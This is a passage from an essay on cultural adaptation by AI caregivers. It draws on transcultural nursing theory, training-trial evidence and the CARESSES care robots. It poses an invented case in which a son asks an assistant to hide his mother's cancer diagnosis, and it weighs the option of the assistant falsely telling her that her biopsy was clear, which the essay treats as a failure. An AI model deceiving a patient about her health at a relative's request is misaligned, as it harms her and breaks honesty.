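# How far an AI caregiver should adapt to a patient's culture

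## What an AI caregiver is asked to adapt

An AI caregiver is a robot, chatbot or home assistant that supports a patient's health or daily life through conversation or action. It might remind her to take her tablets or explain a lab result. Patients differ in how they expect a stranger to address them, who makes medical decisions in their families, and what they think a sick person should be told. Nurses have studied these differences for decades, since Madeleine Leininger founded the field of transcultural nursing. Developers of AI caregivers now have to decide which of a patient's norms the system should adopt and which commitments it should keep with every patient.

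AI caregivers are already in use. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop device shaped like a small lamp, with a swivelling head and a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, it starts conversations. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an 88-year-old widower in New York State whose ElliQ greets him every morning and asks how he slept. The device can also remind its owner about medication, and approved relatives can use it to send messages and make video calls. The subscription starts at $40 a month, plus a $250 initiation fee.

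Care homes are trying out larger machines. UC Davis (2026) announced a year-long study of Abi, a humanoid companion robot, with up to 25 residents of a memory-care unit near Sacramento. Abi can speak up to 90 languages, but speaking a patient's language is not enough to establish her preferences, such as whether a Mandarin-speaking woman wants her daughter in the room when the doctor calls.

Chatbots reach far more people than either. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Since July 2026, the company has let users in the United States connect their medical records so that the chatbot can compare a new test result with earlier ones. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients for four weeks through diaries and interviews. The patients used language models to make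 sense of jargon, to negotiate decisions with their clinicians, and for comfort. A sample of 25 can't show how common each use is, but it does show that some patients use chatbots in the conversations where cultural differences matter most.

Some people object to calling software a "caregiver". In *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney argue that software doesn't feel or relate to anyone, and that people who accept that it "cares" will slowly come to expect less of care. The point about feelings seems fair, and "AI caregiver" should be read as the name of a job, not a claim about a state of mind. They also worry that warm language can hide whose interests a product serves, which is harder to dismiss. When a relative pays for the machine that an old woman talks to all day, it is reasonable to ask whose interests it serves.

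### Norms and what they serve

Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) define culture as "the shared way of life of a group of people" in *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, an early paper from a project to build care robots that adapt to culture. Their definition includes beliefs, values, language, food and etiquette. They add that cultures keep changing and that a nation with a cultural identity is not necessarily uniform. From nursing they take the term *cultural competence*, the capacity to give effective care that takes account of a person's cultural beliefs, behaviour and needs.

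A *norm* is a shared expectation about how to behave, such as addressing an older person by title. A *value* is what the norm serves, which here is respect for age. Distinguishing them is useful because opposite norms can serve the same value.

Two scenarios that nursing experts wrote for the CARESSES robots show how. Mrs Christou, 75, is a Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. The robot asks whether she would like to be "Kyria Maria" (*Kyria* is Greek for Mrs), and she is pleased, because that is how people address an older woman in Cyprus. Mrs Smith, also 75, is English and used to teach in a school. The robot calls her Dorothy. So one norm requires a title and the other drops it. Bruno and colleagues connect Mrs Christou's title with respect for her age. They give no reason for Mrs Smith's first name, but the natural reading is that it treats her as an equal and a familiar, which is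 respect in another form. (A real Mrs Smith might much prefer "Mrs Smith". The robot could ask her, as it asked Mrs Christou.)

A *core commitment* is something the caregiver upholds for every patient. Not deceiving a patient about her health is the obvious candidate. *Adaptation* is a change in how the caregiver acts, based on what it knows about the patient, that leaves its core commitments the same. Calling one patient "Kyria Maria" and another "Dorothy" is adaptation. If the caregiver stopped treating respect as worth protecting, that would be *value drift*, even if its manners stayed perfect.

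A robot can switch from a first name ("Dorothy") to a title and first name ("Kyria Maria") without anyone losing anything, but many clashes of norms are not like this. For example, one norm has relatives shield a sick person from bad news, and another has doctors tell her directly. Both serve her welfare, but "welfare" is so broad that almost every norm serves it. More specifically, the first norm spares her distress, and the second lets her decide what to do about her illness. Replacing one with the other may therefore deprive her of something she cares about.

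### Manner, advice and whose word counts

An AI caregiver might change three things for a patient's culture: its manner, its advice, and whose instructions it follows. Bruno and colleagues complain that robots of their day reasoned only about "what to do" for a person and ignored "how" to do it. This distinction is useful, but "what to do" covers both the caregiver's advice and whose instructions it follows, which need to be separated.

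Manner covers tone, titles, gestures and directness. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot in a New Hampshire apartment that asks a man with dementia, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no." A blunt closed question may be exactly right for him. In another of the CARESSES scenarios, the robot helps Mrs Yamada, a Japanese woman who spent 40 years performing the tea ceremony, so it avoids direct questions altogether. It mentions that a video call to her family is possible, then checks her face for a reaction. Both robots are finding out whether the person wants what they offer.

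Entertainment is about as easy to adapt. On its first day in California, Abi sang "You Are My Sunshine", and the residents joined in. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a visit to a Shenzhen nursing home where one robot recited a well-loved poem by Xu Zhimo while another led a group in tai chi. It is hard to object to either choice.

Advice is what the caregiver recommends, such as what to cook, when to take a tablet, or whether to bring someone to an appointment. Culture should shape much of it. Menu advice is useless to a diabetic patient if it assumes a kitchen she doesn't have or tastes she doesn't share. But the disease limits how far advice can adapt, in a way that it doesn't limit etiquette, because carbohydrates raise her blood sugar whatever dish they are in. A mistake can do physical harm, though the patient hears the advice and can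 ignore it or argue.

(The line between advising people and overruling them isn't always sharp. UNH (2026), the University of New Hampshire, whose researchers developed the dementia-care system in that apartment, describes a robot that issues reminders and also ensures that people comply with them. That is already somewhat more than advice.)

Whose word the caregiver follows is the hardest of the three to adapt, mainly because mistakes are harder to correct. If a robot addresses Mrs Christou too familiarly, she notices and can correct it. The CARESSES design relies on such corrections. The robot starts with a guess based on the person's cultural group and refines it as she expresses her own preferences. But suppose the robot guesses from her culture that her family should decide what she is told, and the guess is wrong about her. She can't object to an answer being withheld if she doesn't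 know that it was. The mistake prevents the feedback that would have exposed it, so it can continue unnoticed for months.

Some customs are also harder for the caregiver to verify. The patient herself usually tells the caregiver what is customary for titles and food, but a claim about who has authority over her may come from the relative who would hold it. That relative may be sincere, devoted to her, and even right, but has an interest in the answer and is often the caregiver's only source.

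Following the family is sometimes a way of following the patient. A woman who has told her daughter "you deal with the doctors, I don't want to hear about it" has made her own decision, and a caregiver that goes through the daughter is respecting it. But the daughter could tell the caregiver to go through her even if her mother had never said anything of the kind, and the caregiver can't tell from that instruction alone whether the decision was the mother's.

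Product design makes this worse, because "do what the user wants" doesn't specify who the user is. By default, OpenAI's ChatGPT asks permission before it draws on connected medical records, which is sensible when the account holder is also the patient. The sales page for ElliQ addresses people with "aging loved ones" and defines a "Caregiver" as a primary contact with access to the full companion app. The page doesn't suggest that a relative can tell the device what not to mention. But it is ordinary for one person to run the account while another talks to the device, and the software has to give each of them some say.

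### The case of Mrs Lin

Mrs Lin is an invented patient, and her case is there to be varied.

Mrs Lin, who is 76 and mentally competent, moved from Tianjin to Manchester. Her son set up an AI assistant in her home and pays for it. When a biopsy shows that she has cancer, he tells the assistant not to mention it. Mrs Lin then asks the assistant what the doctor found.

The technology in the story is only a little ahead of what companies sell today. According to Health Tech World's *Cera signs up one new local government every week* (2026), the British home-care company Cera is putting robots into people's homes to remind them about medicines, food and drink, and to connect them with care teams and relatives. The pace of the rollout is the company's own account. ChatGPT can connect to medical records, but so far only for American users. If the two were combined, an assistant in a Manchester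 flat could have access to the biopsy result.

It matters that Mrs Lin is competent, unlike the people with dementia whom Abi and the New Hampshire robot serve. If she could no longer understand the news or weigh it, this would be a different problem. It also matters that she has asked, because the assistant now has to give some reply. An assistant that only had to avoid raising the subject would face an easier problem.

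Other facts are missing, and a reader who already feels sure of the answer may be filling them in. We don't know whether she has ever told her son how much she would want to know, or whether she realises that he can give the assistant instructions. The doctor may be going to tell her on Thursday, or may have spoken only to the son. She may have arrived last spring or forty years ago. The cancer may or may not be very treatable.

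The mother and son disagree about who decides what she is told. They probably agree about the assistant's manner, since both would presumably like it to speak to her in her own language, use a respectful form of address and be gentle. They might not disagree much about its advice either. For example, both might welcome a suggestion that he come with her to the next appointment.

The assistant could tell Mrs Lin that the biopsy found cancer, or first ask how much she would like to know and from whom. It could refer her to the doctor, with or without adding that her son has asked it not to discuss the result. It could also claim not to know or say that the doctor found nothing serious, but both would be false. The true replies differ greatly in how much she learns, and even the most evasive gives something away. If the assistant has talked freely about every blood test for two years and now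 suggests that she ask the doctor, she may well conclude that something is wrong.

### Two ways to fail

An AI caregiver can get such cases wrong by imposing a single culture's norms on everyone. Bruno and colleagues list an appreciation of "the dangers of ethnocentricity" among the first steps towards cultural competence, and the danger is greatest when people don't recognise their own norm as a norm. Suppose the designers give the assistant a fixed rule that any competent adult who asks for a result gets all of it, at once, with no relatives involved. The rule treats every patient alike, and to the designers it may look like plain good practice. But if Mrs Lin would have wanted her son beside her, or would rather have heard the result from him, the rule overrides her wishes even though it is meant to protect her right to decide.

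The opposite failure is to give up a commitment because somebody says that a culture requires it. Mrs Lin's son explains that Chinese families don't tell the patient, and the assistant takes his word for it and falsely tells her that her biopsy was clear. He could be wrong about Chinese families. He could also be right about many of them but wrong about his mother, in which case the assistant has stereotyped her by assuming that she wants what others in the group want. An assistant that gives way without finding out what she wants has relied on a generalisation instead of anything she said. Even if the claim is true of her, the assistant may not be justified in deceiving her. That depends on whether the commitment not to deceive patients should be kept everywhere, which needs a separate argument.

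An assistant can adapt to a patient's culture too little in one way and too much in another, so these failures are not opposite ends of a single scale with the right amount of cultural sensitivity in the middle. It could call Mrs Lin by her first name, in brisk English, and then tell her on her son's instructions that the doctor found nothing. Making it more deferential to culture across the board would improve the greeting but make the false answer more likely.

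## How transcultural nursing decides when to adapt care

Madeleine Leininger (1925–2012) was working as a children's nurse in a psychiatric setting in the United States when she noticed that her patients' behaviour differed with their ethnic background. She later took a doctorate in anthropology. According to *Cultural Care in Nursing* (Seaton, 2010), a critical history of the field, Leininger came to think that American nurses were applying the values of the Anglo-American majority to everyone, and that those values suited many patients badly. In the 1960s she studied how the Gadsup people of New Guinea cared for one another. Her theory of Culture Care Diversity and Universality grew out of this work.

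The name sums up her main claim that some parts of care are common to all cultures and others vary. In *Ethnonursing*, McFarland, Mixer and colleagues (2012) give examples from interview studies in the United States. German-American Lutherans, African-American Baptists, Anglo-American Methodists and Muslims from Lebanese and Syrian families all valued care from their families, but they didn't all count the same people as family. In one retirement home, the Anglo-American residents had a Methodist chaplain and visiting church choirs. The African-American residents had help from fellow church members they regarded as kin, who did their banking and laundry and drove them to the dentist.

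The studies are weak evidence for a universal core of care, because all these groups lived in one country and it isn't very surprising that they all value family. The studies are better evidence that the variations matter in practice. For example, a home that allowed only blood relatives to handle residents' money would take family care away from one group and hardly affect the other.

Leininger called her goal *culturally congruent care*. McFarland and colleagues define it as actions and decisions that fit people's ways of life and that promote well-being or a dignified death. Care can often do both, but a custom may fit a patient's way of life and still make her ill, and then the nurse needs a way to decide how to respond.

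### Keeping, negotiating and changing a custom

Leininger described three modes of action, which the open textbook chapter *Transcultural Nursing Theory* defines. In *preservation or maintenance*, the nurse supports a practice that already helps the patient. In *accommodation or negotiation*, the nurse helps the patient adapt, or negotiate with others, so that care is safe and effective. In *repatterning or restructuring*, the nurse works with the patient to change a way of living for the sake of the patient's health.

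Preservation is the easiest choice. German was the first language of most residents in a Lutheran nursing home that McFarland and colleagues describe, and the chapel held a weekly service in German. Residents said the chaplain's spiritual care helped them get through each day. Nobody needed persuading, and the staff only had to recognize that the custom was worth keeping.

*Nursing care for the Warao people* (Lima, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case in Maceió, Brazil, where a team treats people living on the streets and in shelters. In 2022 its patients included about 100 Warao, an Indigenous people from Venezuela. By Warao tradition, a shaman makes the first diagnosis, and sick people go to a doctor only after the shaman releases them.

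An adolescent boy had tuberculosis with complications, and he and his family refused to let him go into hospital. The nurses respected the refusal. He got worse and ended up in intensive care, where some of the Warao came and demanded his discharge. The nurses negotiated with the family and then with the hospital, which agreed to let the group's spiritual leader in to perform a healing ritual. That was the condition for the boy to stay in his bed. Letting the healer in is a good example of accommodation, because it kept the boy in treatment and the family didn't have to choose between the hospital and the ritual. (Lima and colleagues don't say whether he recovered.)

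The same team describes one attempt at repatterning that seemed to work and one that didn't. The Warao children had cavities and poor oral hygiene, so the nurses handed out kits, made the lessons lively and returned to the subject at every visit. The families were receptive, but the nurses judged the results only by their impressions on later visits and didn't count cavities. They also tried to change how families kept house, because pots and plates stood on the floor and people left waste close to where they lived, but they saw no change in habits.

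Leininger never asked nurses to accept every custom. Where a practice does harm, the nurse should try to change it, which Leininger calls repatterning. The nurse has to do this with the patient, in a way that makes sense within the patient's life, so the attempt can fail. If the family listens politely but keeps the practice, none of Leininger's three modes covers what the nurse should do next.

### Where the nurse has to judge

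The definitions suggest that nurses should keep what helps, adjust what can coexist with treatment, and work to change what harms. The theory leaves the nurse to decide what counts as harm, how much of it is too much, and how long to wait before acting. Fawcett (2018), in *Leininger’s Theory of Culture Care Diversity and Universality*, lists "nursing judgments" as part of the method.

The case of the boy with tuberculosis shows how much is left to the nurse's judgment. Lima and colleagues classify the decision to respect the refusal as preservation. Yet preservation is for practices that do the patient good, and it is far from obvious that staying out of hospital with complicated tuberculosis did the boy good. Tuberculosis also spreads through the air, and each Warao family in the shelters shared a single room. Another nurse could have judged the refusal harmful from the start and begun repatterning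 that day.

The nurses' decision may still have been right. If they had pushed for admission at once, the family might have stopped talking to them, leaving nobody to negotiate with when the boy got worse. But it's hard to see how a nurse could use the theory to choose, since Leininger's terms fit either decision. This suggests that the terms are better for describing a decision afterwards than for making one.

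The boundaries can be vague even in mild cases. A practice question in *Transcultural Nursing Theory* asks students which of four actions is an example of accommodation. Two of the options, encouraging a patient to continue traditional healing alongside prescribed treatment and reworking a diet plan around foods she prefers, both seem defensible. Whether a nurse calls a menu change preservation or accommodation matters little, but whether she tries to preserve a patient's refusal or change it may matter a great deal.

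The theory's definition of health creates a deeper difficulty. McFarland and colleagues reprint a definition of health as a state of well-being "that is culturally defined, valued, and practiced". A nurse needs some standard of health to judge whether a custom is harmful, and this definition takes that standard from the culture that practices the custom. The problem hardly arises for a boy who can't breathe, since his family and the hospital both want him alive, but it does when people disagree about what it means to be well, as they may over whether to shield a dying woman from bad news.

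Accounts of the theory also differ on who judges the care. According to Seaton, Leininger has the nurse, as a trained expert on culture, determine whether care was congruent. But *Perspectives of Refugees from Ukraine on Cultural Identity and Health Care Experiences*, a study that uses the theory, describes the modes as collaborative decisions between the nurse and "the individual/family". The two accounts are compatible as long as the nurse and the patient or family agree.

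The term "individual/family" covers both Mrs Lin, who has asked what the doctor found, and her son, who wants silence about the biopsy. A nurse who regards the family as the client could treat his silence as a custom to preserve. Another might accommodate it by asking Mrs Lin how much she wants to know and whether she would like her son there when she hears it. A nurse who thinks the silence harms her could try to change the son's mind. Fawcett quotes the theory's aim as care that fits "the client, family, or culture group", which doesn't help a nurse whose client and family want different things.

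### Does Leininger treat cultures as fixed?

Leininger wanted nurses to anticipate what patients from a given group would need. Researchers using her method interviewed and observed members of an ethnic group, recorded their beliefs about care, and published the results for nurses to use. By 1992 she was claiming more than 3,000 such studies of over 300 groups.

The Australian nurse Nina Bruni objected in 1988 that this was "freeze framing" other people's cultures. As Seaton reports the argument, Bruni thought nurses would learn a uniform set of beliefs for each group and assume that a patient's country of origin was the most important thing about her. A careful study of families in Tianjin in the 1980s might have been accurate when it was written and still be a poor guide to a woman who has since spent forty years in Manchester. Mulholland argued in 1995 that transcultural nursing presents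 each group as uniform and sharply separate from its neighbours, and Meleis pointed out in 1996 that people within a culture may differ more from one another than from people outside it.

Leininger answered her critics mainly by saying that they didn't understand the theory. In 1994 she wrote that Bruni and the New Zealand nurse Cooney would see how inclusive it was if they were formally trained in it. Her Australian supporter Akram Omeri gave much the same reply in 2003. This is a weak defence, because someone without the training could still be right about stereotyping. Andrews and Boyle, two other leading figures in the field, argued more convincingly in 2007 that nursing reflects the prejudices of the society around it and that transcultural nursing can't be expected to reverse them all. That is a fair answer to critics who wanted the theory to cure racism, but it doesn't answer Bruni's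 objection.

(Seaton isn't a neutral witness here. Her acknowledgements honour Irihapeti Ramsden, the author of the main rival to Leininger's theory, as someone who "led the way". But some of her evidence is easy to check. An article by Leininger in 2007 on the future of the field had 15 references, all of them to Leininger.)

A stronger defence would be that people can use the theory without treating culture as a fixed list. *Transcultural Nursing Theory* directs nurses to listen to the patient's own account before offering any professional knowledge. In the palliative care trial *Effects of the Heart to Heart Card Game*, which used Leininger's model as its framework, patients with advanced cancer chose cards to show what mattered to them, then talked about the end of life. The researchers adjusted each patient's care to what she had shared.

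So Bruni's criticism seems right when a nurse uses information about a group to predict what a patient will want or do. It is much less damaging when she uses that information to think of questions. Leininger encouraged both uses, and a busy nurse would understandably prefer to look things up. *Experiencing Cultural Safety in Nursing Care*, a study of Lao refugees in Japan, shows the differences within a group that she could then miss. Second-generation participants kept some Lao rituals while adopting Japanese medical standards, and others who had migrated as children often acted as go-betweens for their families in hospital. The study draws on Leininger, but it advises nurses to ask what matters to each patient and family instead of relying on "cultural facts".

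### The four stages of Papadopoulos, Tilki and Taylor

British nurses took up transcultural nursing with reservations. Gerrish and Papadopoulos complained in 1999 that Leininger concentrated on expertise about particular ethnic groups and neglected racism and the social and economic conditions that make minority patients ill. A year earlier, Irena Papadopoulos, Mary Tilki and Gina Taylor had published a model that gives these factors more weight. The designers of the CARESSES robots later drew on this model.

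It has four stages. In *cultural awareness*, the nurse examines her own background and notices which of her assumptions come from it. *Cultural knowledge* is what she learns about other people's health beliefs and circumstances, including the inequalities that affect them. *Cultural sensitivity* means that she should build trust and respect with the patient and treat them as a partner. *Cultural competence* means using all of this to assess and care for someone, and it includes challenging discrimination.

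With Mrs Lin, a nurse might first realise that "patients should hear their own results first" is a norm she herself grew up with. She might then learn that some Chinese families try to shield a sick relative from bad news, and that others don't. She would show sensitivity in how she raised the matter, for instance by waiting until Mrs Lin's son isn't answering for her and then asking Mrs Lin how she likes to receive medical news. She would show competence by acting on the answer.

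The order is sensible, because a nurse who learns facts about other cultures before she has noticed her own will tend to see other people's customs as departures from normal. But the model describes how a nurse becomes able to give good care, and it has no rule for what to do when a custom harms someone. On that point it leaves about as much to judgement as Leininger does. Awareness is also hard to apply to an AI caregiver. A robot has no upbringing to reflect on, so its designers have to do the reflecting before they know who the patient will be.

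### Cultural safety and who does the judging

Irihapeti Ramsden (1946–2003), a Māori nurse in New Zealand, started instead from the fact that Māori had worse health than other New Zealanders. She traced much of this to colonisation and to a health service built by and for the settlers' descendants. Teaching nurses about Māori customs wouldn't change who ran that service. The term *cultural safety* came from Māori nursing students, and Ramsden developed it into a model of nursing. Nurses in New Zealand must now meet its requirements to register.

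Under cultural safety, the patient decides whether care was acceptable. New Zealand's Nursing Council defines cultural safety as effective nursing of a person or family from another culture "as determined by that person or family". Care is unsafe if it "diminishes, demeans or disempowers" someone's cultural identity and well-being. Making the patient the judge reverses Leininger's arrangement, in which the nurse is the expert and assesses whether care fits the patient's culture.

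Ramsden also thought nurses should study their own attitudes and the power that comes with the job, rather than other people's customs. She called lessons in those customs "cultural tourism", partly because she thought they led to stereotypes and partly because she thought the knowledge belonged to the people themselves. A nurse may decide who can visit, or whose account of an illness goes into the notes, without thinking of either as a use of power. Ramsden held that every meeting between a nurse and a patient is between two cultures, even if both people belong to the same ethnic group, because they will differ in age, class, belief or something else.

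In their account of the failed hygiene lessons in Brazil, Lima and colleagues attribute the pots on the floor to Warao custom, and they mention that families back home live in riverside houses with little furniture. But in Maceió each family, however large, had a single room, so some of what the nurses took for a habit may have been due to a lack of shelves. A nurse trained to ask about power and resources would probably start with the housing, which a nurse trained to ask about customs could overlook. To their credit, the team discussed their own prejudices about the way the families lived.

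Some of Ramsden's colleagues rejected Leininger's theory. Coup wrote in 1996 that adopting it in New Zealand would extend the experience of colonisation. By the next year the two sides were barely discussing the same subject, and Leininger replied that her critics were "excessively focused on cultural safety, power, social inequalities".

Cultural safety is difficult to teach. New Zealand had no standard national curriculum for it, some lecturers felt unprepared, and one study found that students generally did not understand it clearly. Ramsden herself complained that nurses preferred information they could "quantify and repeat back". It is also unclear how a nurse can plan care based on a judgement the patient makes afterwards, although asking the patient along the way would help.

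Two further problems matter more for an AI caregiver. The Nursing Council's definition refers to "that person or family", so it has the same gap as Leininger's theory when the patient and family disagree. Mrs Lin's verdict is also good evidence about whether anyone demeaned her, but not about whether anyone deceived her, because she can't object to a false answer that she believes.

### Cultural humility

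Two American doctors, Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García, objected in 1998 to the word "competence". In *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence*, they describe a nurse caring for a Latina patient a few hours after an operation. A Latino doctor said the patient seemed to be in a lot of pain. The nurse dismissed this because she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients exaggerate their pain.

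The nurse's cultural training made her care worse, at least for that patient, because it gave her a reason to ignore both the woman's moaning and a colleague who was trying to correct her. Tervalon and Murray-García instead propose *cultural humility*, a lifelong habit of self-criticism combined with an effort to reduce the imbalance of power between clinician and patient and to work with communities as partners. Beeston, Chitrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural competency and inclusion training for healthcare professionals*, say it is now widely agreed that no individual can be competent in all cultures.

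Humility overlaps a good deal with the awareness stage in Papadopoulos, Tilki and Taylor's model and with Ramsden's attention to power. Its advantage is that clinicians learn to see their own confidence as a danger in itself. But a humble clinician still has to decide what to do. Doubting her own assumptions would have helped the nurse in the story see the woman's pain, but it wouldn't have helped the team in Maceió decide when to stop respecting the boy's refusal. Humility could even become an excuse for leaving a harmful practice alone. Patients may also get tired of explaining their background to every new member of staff.

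### Does training nurses help patients?

All these models are meant to improve care, but researchers have mostly measured whether staff feel more competent after learning them, which is easier than measuring whether patients do better.

Beeston and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of training for working health staff, and 17 reported some improvement in knowledge, attitudes or self-reported behaviour. However, only four of the studies had a control or comparison group, and only six followed staff up beyond the period right after training. Three of the 21 used the Papadopoulos, Tilki and Taylor model, and all three were among the four studies that showed no notable change or gave too little data to tell. Three studies are too few to count against the model, but they don't give it much support either.

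*Impact of educational interventions on the cultural competencies of nurses and students* (Toribio Martínez, Echevarría Pérez and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for nurses and nursing students and found large gains in knowledge and confidence. The pooled figures deserve little weight, because the studies' results differed too much for an average to describe any of them very well. In the analysis of cultural skills, I², which measures how far studies disagree beyond chance, was 100 per cent, the top of its scale.

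There is much less evidence about patients. In 2014, Cochrane's *Cultural competence education for health professionals* found five randomised trials, with 337 professionals and 8,400 patients. (Cochrane is a network that reviews medical evidence.) The results that matter most for patients were these:

| What the trial measured | Patients | Result with training, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
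| Reaching a cholesterol target, in people with diabetes | 2,699 | 2 percentage points lower (95% interval: 6 lower to 2 higher) |
| Weight loss | 68* | No clear difference |
| Mutual understanding between doctor and patient | 109 | Better by about a fifth of a standard deviation (interval: 0 to 0.42) |
| Attending planned counselling | 28* | 1.53 times as likely (interval: 1.03 to 2.27) |

*Effective sample size, after allowing for patients who shared a clinician or clinic.*

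The largest trial found no benefit to health, and its confidence interval is narrow enough to make a large benefit for cholesterol unlikely. The gains were in how well doctors and patients understood each other and how many women came back, which is roughly where one would expect cultural training to help first. But these gains come from small samples, and Cochrane rated the evidence for both as low quality.

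A newer review, *Effectiveness of nurses´ cultural competence interventions on patient-related outcomes* (Osmancevic, 2026), found hardly more evidence. A search of seven databases up to September 2023 yielded only three eligible studies, one of them randomised. Two measured patient satisfaction and found no significant difference. The third, which combined online and offline courses, reported a significant difference in patients' trust in their nurses and satisfaction with nursing care.

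Some reviewers are more positive. An earlier meta-analysis by Govere and Govere, which Toribio Martínez and colleagues cite, linked training to higher patient satisfaction. *Healthcare Professionals' Cultural Competence in Diabetes Care* describes a pharmacist-led programme after which Asian patients' average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, fell from 6.9 to 6.7. But the same review found that effects were often small and tended to fade. In one study, staff attitudes improved right after the training but later fell below their starting level.

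Adapting care to culture could still be useful despite these results. A trial of training may have a poor result because the course didn't change what clinicians do, or because the change didn't help anyone. Software might do better on the first step, since a developer can make an AI caregiver ask about food or forms of address every time, without tapering off after two months. These trials provide little evidence about whether asking improves anyone's health.

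None of the five trials that Cochrane reviewed assessed adverse outcomes either. They had no measure that would have shown whether any of the 337 professionals left their training as sure about other people's pain as the nurse in Tervalon and Murray-García's story.

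## The CARESSES robots: how they adapted and what the trial found

CARESSES (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support), the project behind Mrs Christou and Mrs Yamada, aimed to program cultural competence into a robot. The European Union and the Japanese government funded it from 2017. Roboticists worked with specialists in transcultural nursing, including Irena Papadopoulos, and built on her four-stage model. They used Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics that is about four feet tall, talks, gestures and carries a touch screen.

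An earlier experiment gave some reason to expect this to help. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) describes how American and Chinese participants could use a robot's suggestions to solve a task. They trusted the robot more, and worked with it more effectively, when it followed the norms of their own culture. That result concerns trust during one task, whereas CARESSES tested whether a robot of this kind would make older people in care homes feel better.

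### A first guess from the country

To decide how the robot should first behave with someone it hadn't met, Bruno and colleagues started with country scores from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, and combined them with more specific information about each cultural group. Hofstede scored countries from 0 to 100 on six scales. In a country that scores high on *individualism*, people mostly look after themselves and their immediate families. In a country that scores low, which Hofstede called collectivist, they can expect relatives or another close group to look after them. Another scale, *uncertainty avoidance*, measures how uncomfortable people are with the unfamiliar. The scores compare countries and don't describe any individual.

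The scripted scenarios include notes on what the robot is relying on at each point. It offers to call Mrs Christou "Kyria Maria" because, according to the note, Greek Cypriot culture resembles that of Greece, where people respect hierarchy. Her answer confirms that the guess is right for her. She names the robot Sofia after her late mother, and it replies that it is honoured. The robot is careful about her title, but it has already hugged her without asking. She smiles and hugs it back in the script, though a real person in her place might not have welcomed the hug.

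The scenario with Mrs Yamada also uses Hofstede's country scores. After the robot mentions video calls, she talks about her family, then hesitates and asks for a manual. According to the note, Japan is among the most uncertainty-avoiding countries. Even if that is true, a 75-year-old of any nationality might want instructions before her first video call. The robot offers to place the call for her and encourages her to try. This is a good response to what she said, and it would have been just as good without the country score.

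Culture can also change the robot's plans. Bruno and colleagues imagine all three robots helping with lunch. Mrs Smith's robot orders food online, Mrs Christou's listens while she chats about cooking, and Mrs Yamada's cooks with her. Their stated reason for encouraging Mrs Yamada to cook is that she needs the exercise, so her plan is partly medical as well as cultural.

### How the robot learned about one person

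*Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) explains how the project turned this kind of knowledge into software. Nursing experts wrote guidelines for English, Indian and Japanese residents. Each guideline specifies a time of day, a cultural group, a topic or action, and things the robot can say. One has the robot talk about films with an Indian resident in the afternoon and ask about her favourite Hindi film.

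Each guideline also has a *likeliness*, an estimate of the probability that it fits a given member of the group. The experts used five grades, which the software converts into 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Sgorbissa and colleagues say they inferred these rough figures from the literature and the web because precise ones would have been very hard to obtain. A likeliness of "High" is only 0.4, so by the designers' estimate the robot will be wrong about such a preference more often than right.

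The software's *cultural knowledge base* holds general concepts, facts about each group, and facts about the person. The general concepts cover every culture in the system, whoever the robot is talking to, so it can discuss Clint Eastwood with an Indian resident who loves him, rather than only Bollywood.

Suppose the resident is Mrs Sonali Chaterjee, one of the project's invented users, and she mentions films. The robot looks for the film topic with the highest likeliness for her group, finds Bollywood, and asks whether she likes it. The software then creates an entry for her, with a value of 1 if she says yes, 0 if she says no, and something in between if she says "sometimes". From then on, this entry takes priority over the one for her group. Mrs Chaterjee does like Bollywood films, but she dislikes love stories, which the guidelines rated as likely to appeal to her, and loves bridge, which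 they rated as unlikely to.

The robot then spreads what it has learned to related topics. It does this with a Bayesian network, a set of probabilities linked so that a change in one changes the others. Some invented numbers show the idea. Say the robot starts with a 10 per cent probability that Mrs Chaterjee enjoys English pastimes in general. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who enjoy them like bridge, and 5 per cent of everyone else does. Once she says that she likes bridge, the probability that she enjoys English pastimes becomes

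0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

After a single answer about cards, the robot is much more likely to bring up other English hobbies, and it doesn't have to ask about each one separately.

It is slightly odd that the robot corrects a guess about Mrs Chaterjee as an Indian by making a new guess about her as a person with English tastes. In a demonstration, an Indian character named Kabir talks about wearing a kimono, and the robot later asks him about Japanese breakfasts. *Paving the Way* insists that a culturally competent robot should avoid stereotypes, and the CARESSES robot does check its guesses by asking. *Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?* argues that stereotypes overwhelm social robotics and that current methods may be unable to represent culture adequately at all. That objection seems too strong when a robot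 is choosing a topic for small talk, because Kabir can just say that he doesn't want a Japanese breakfast. It has more force when the person can't see or correct the guess.

The nursing experts summarized the procedure as ADORE: assess, do, observe, revise, evaluate. The software implemented two of these steps only partly. "Observe" was supposed to include the person's visible reactions, but when the robot greeted Kabir with a namaste, the software didn't take his reaction into account. "Evaluate" was supposed to mean judging the effects of an action by ethical principles. In the software, this became rules that check whether a suggestion suits the moment, for instance that films are for the afternoon and that the robot should speak more quietly in the evening. These rules are sensible, but they can't detect when a culturally appropriate action is wrong.

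### The control robot

To find out whether cultural knowledge makes a difference, the project needed a control robot with the same functions but less of that knowledge. Such a robot is hard to design because it still has to greet people somehow, and designers who pick what seems neutral to them may give it their own manners. *Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot* (Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by having the control robot choose at random.

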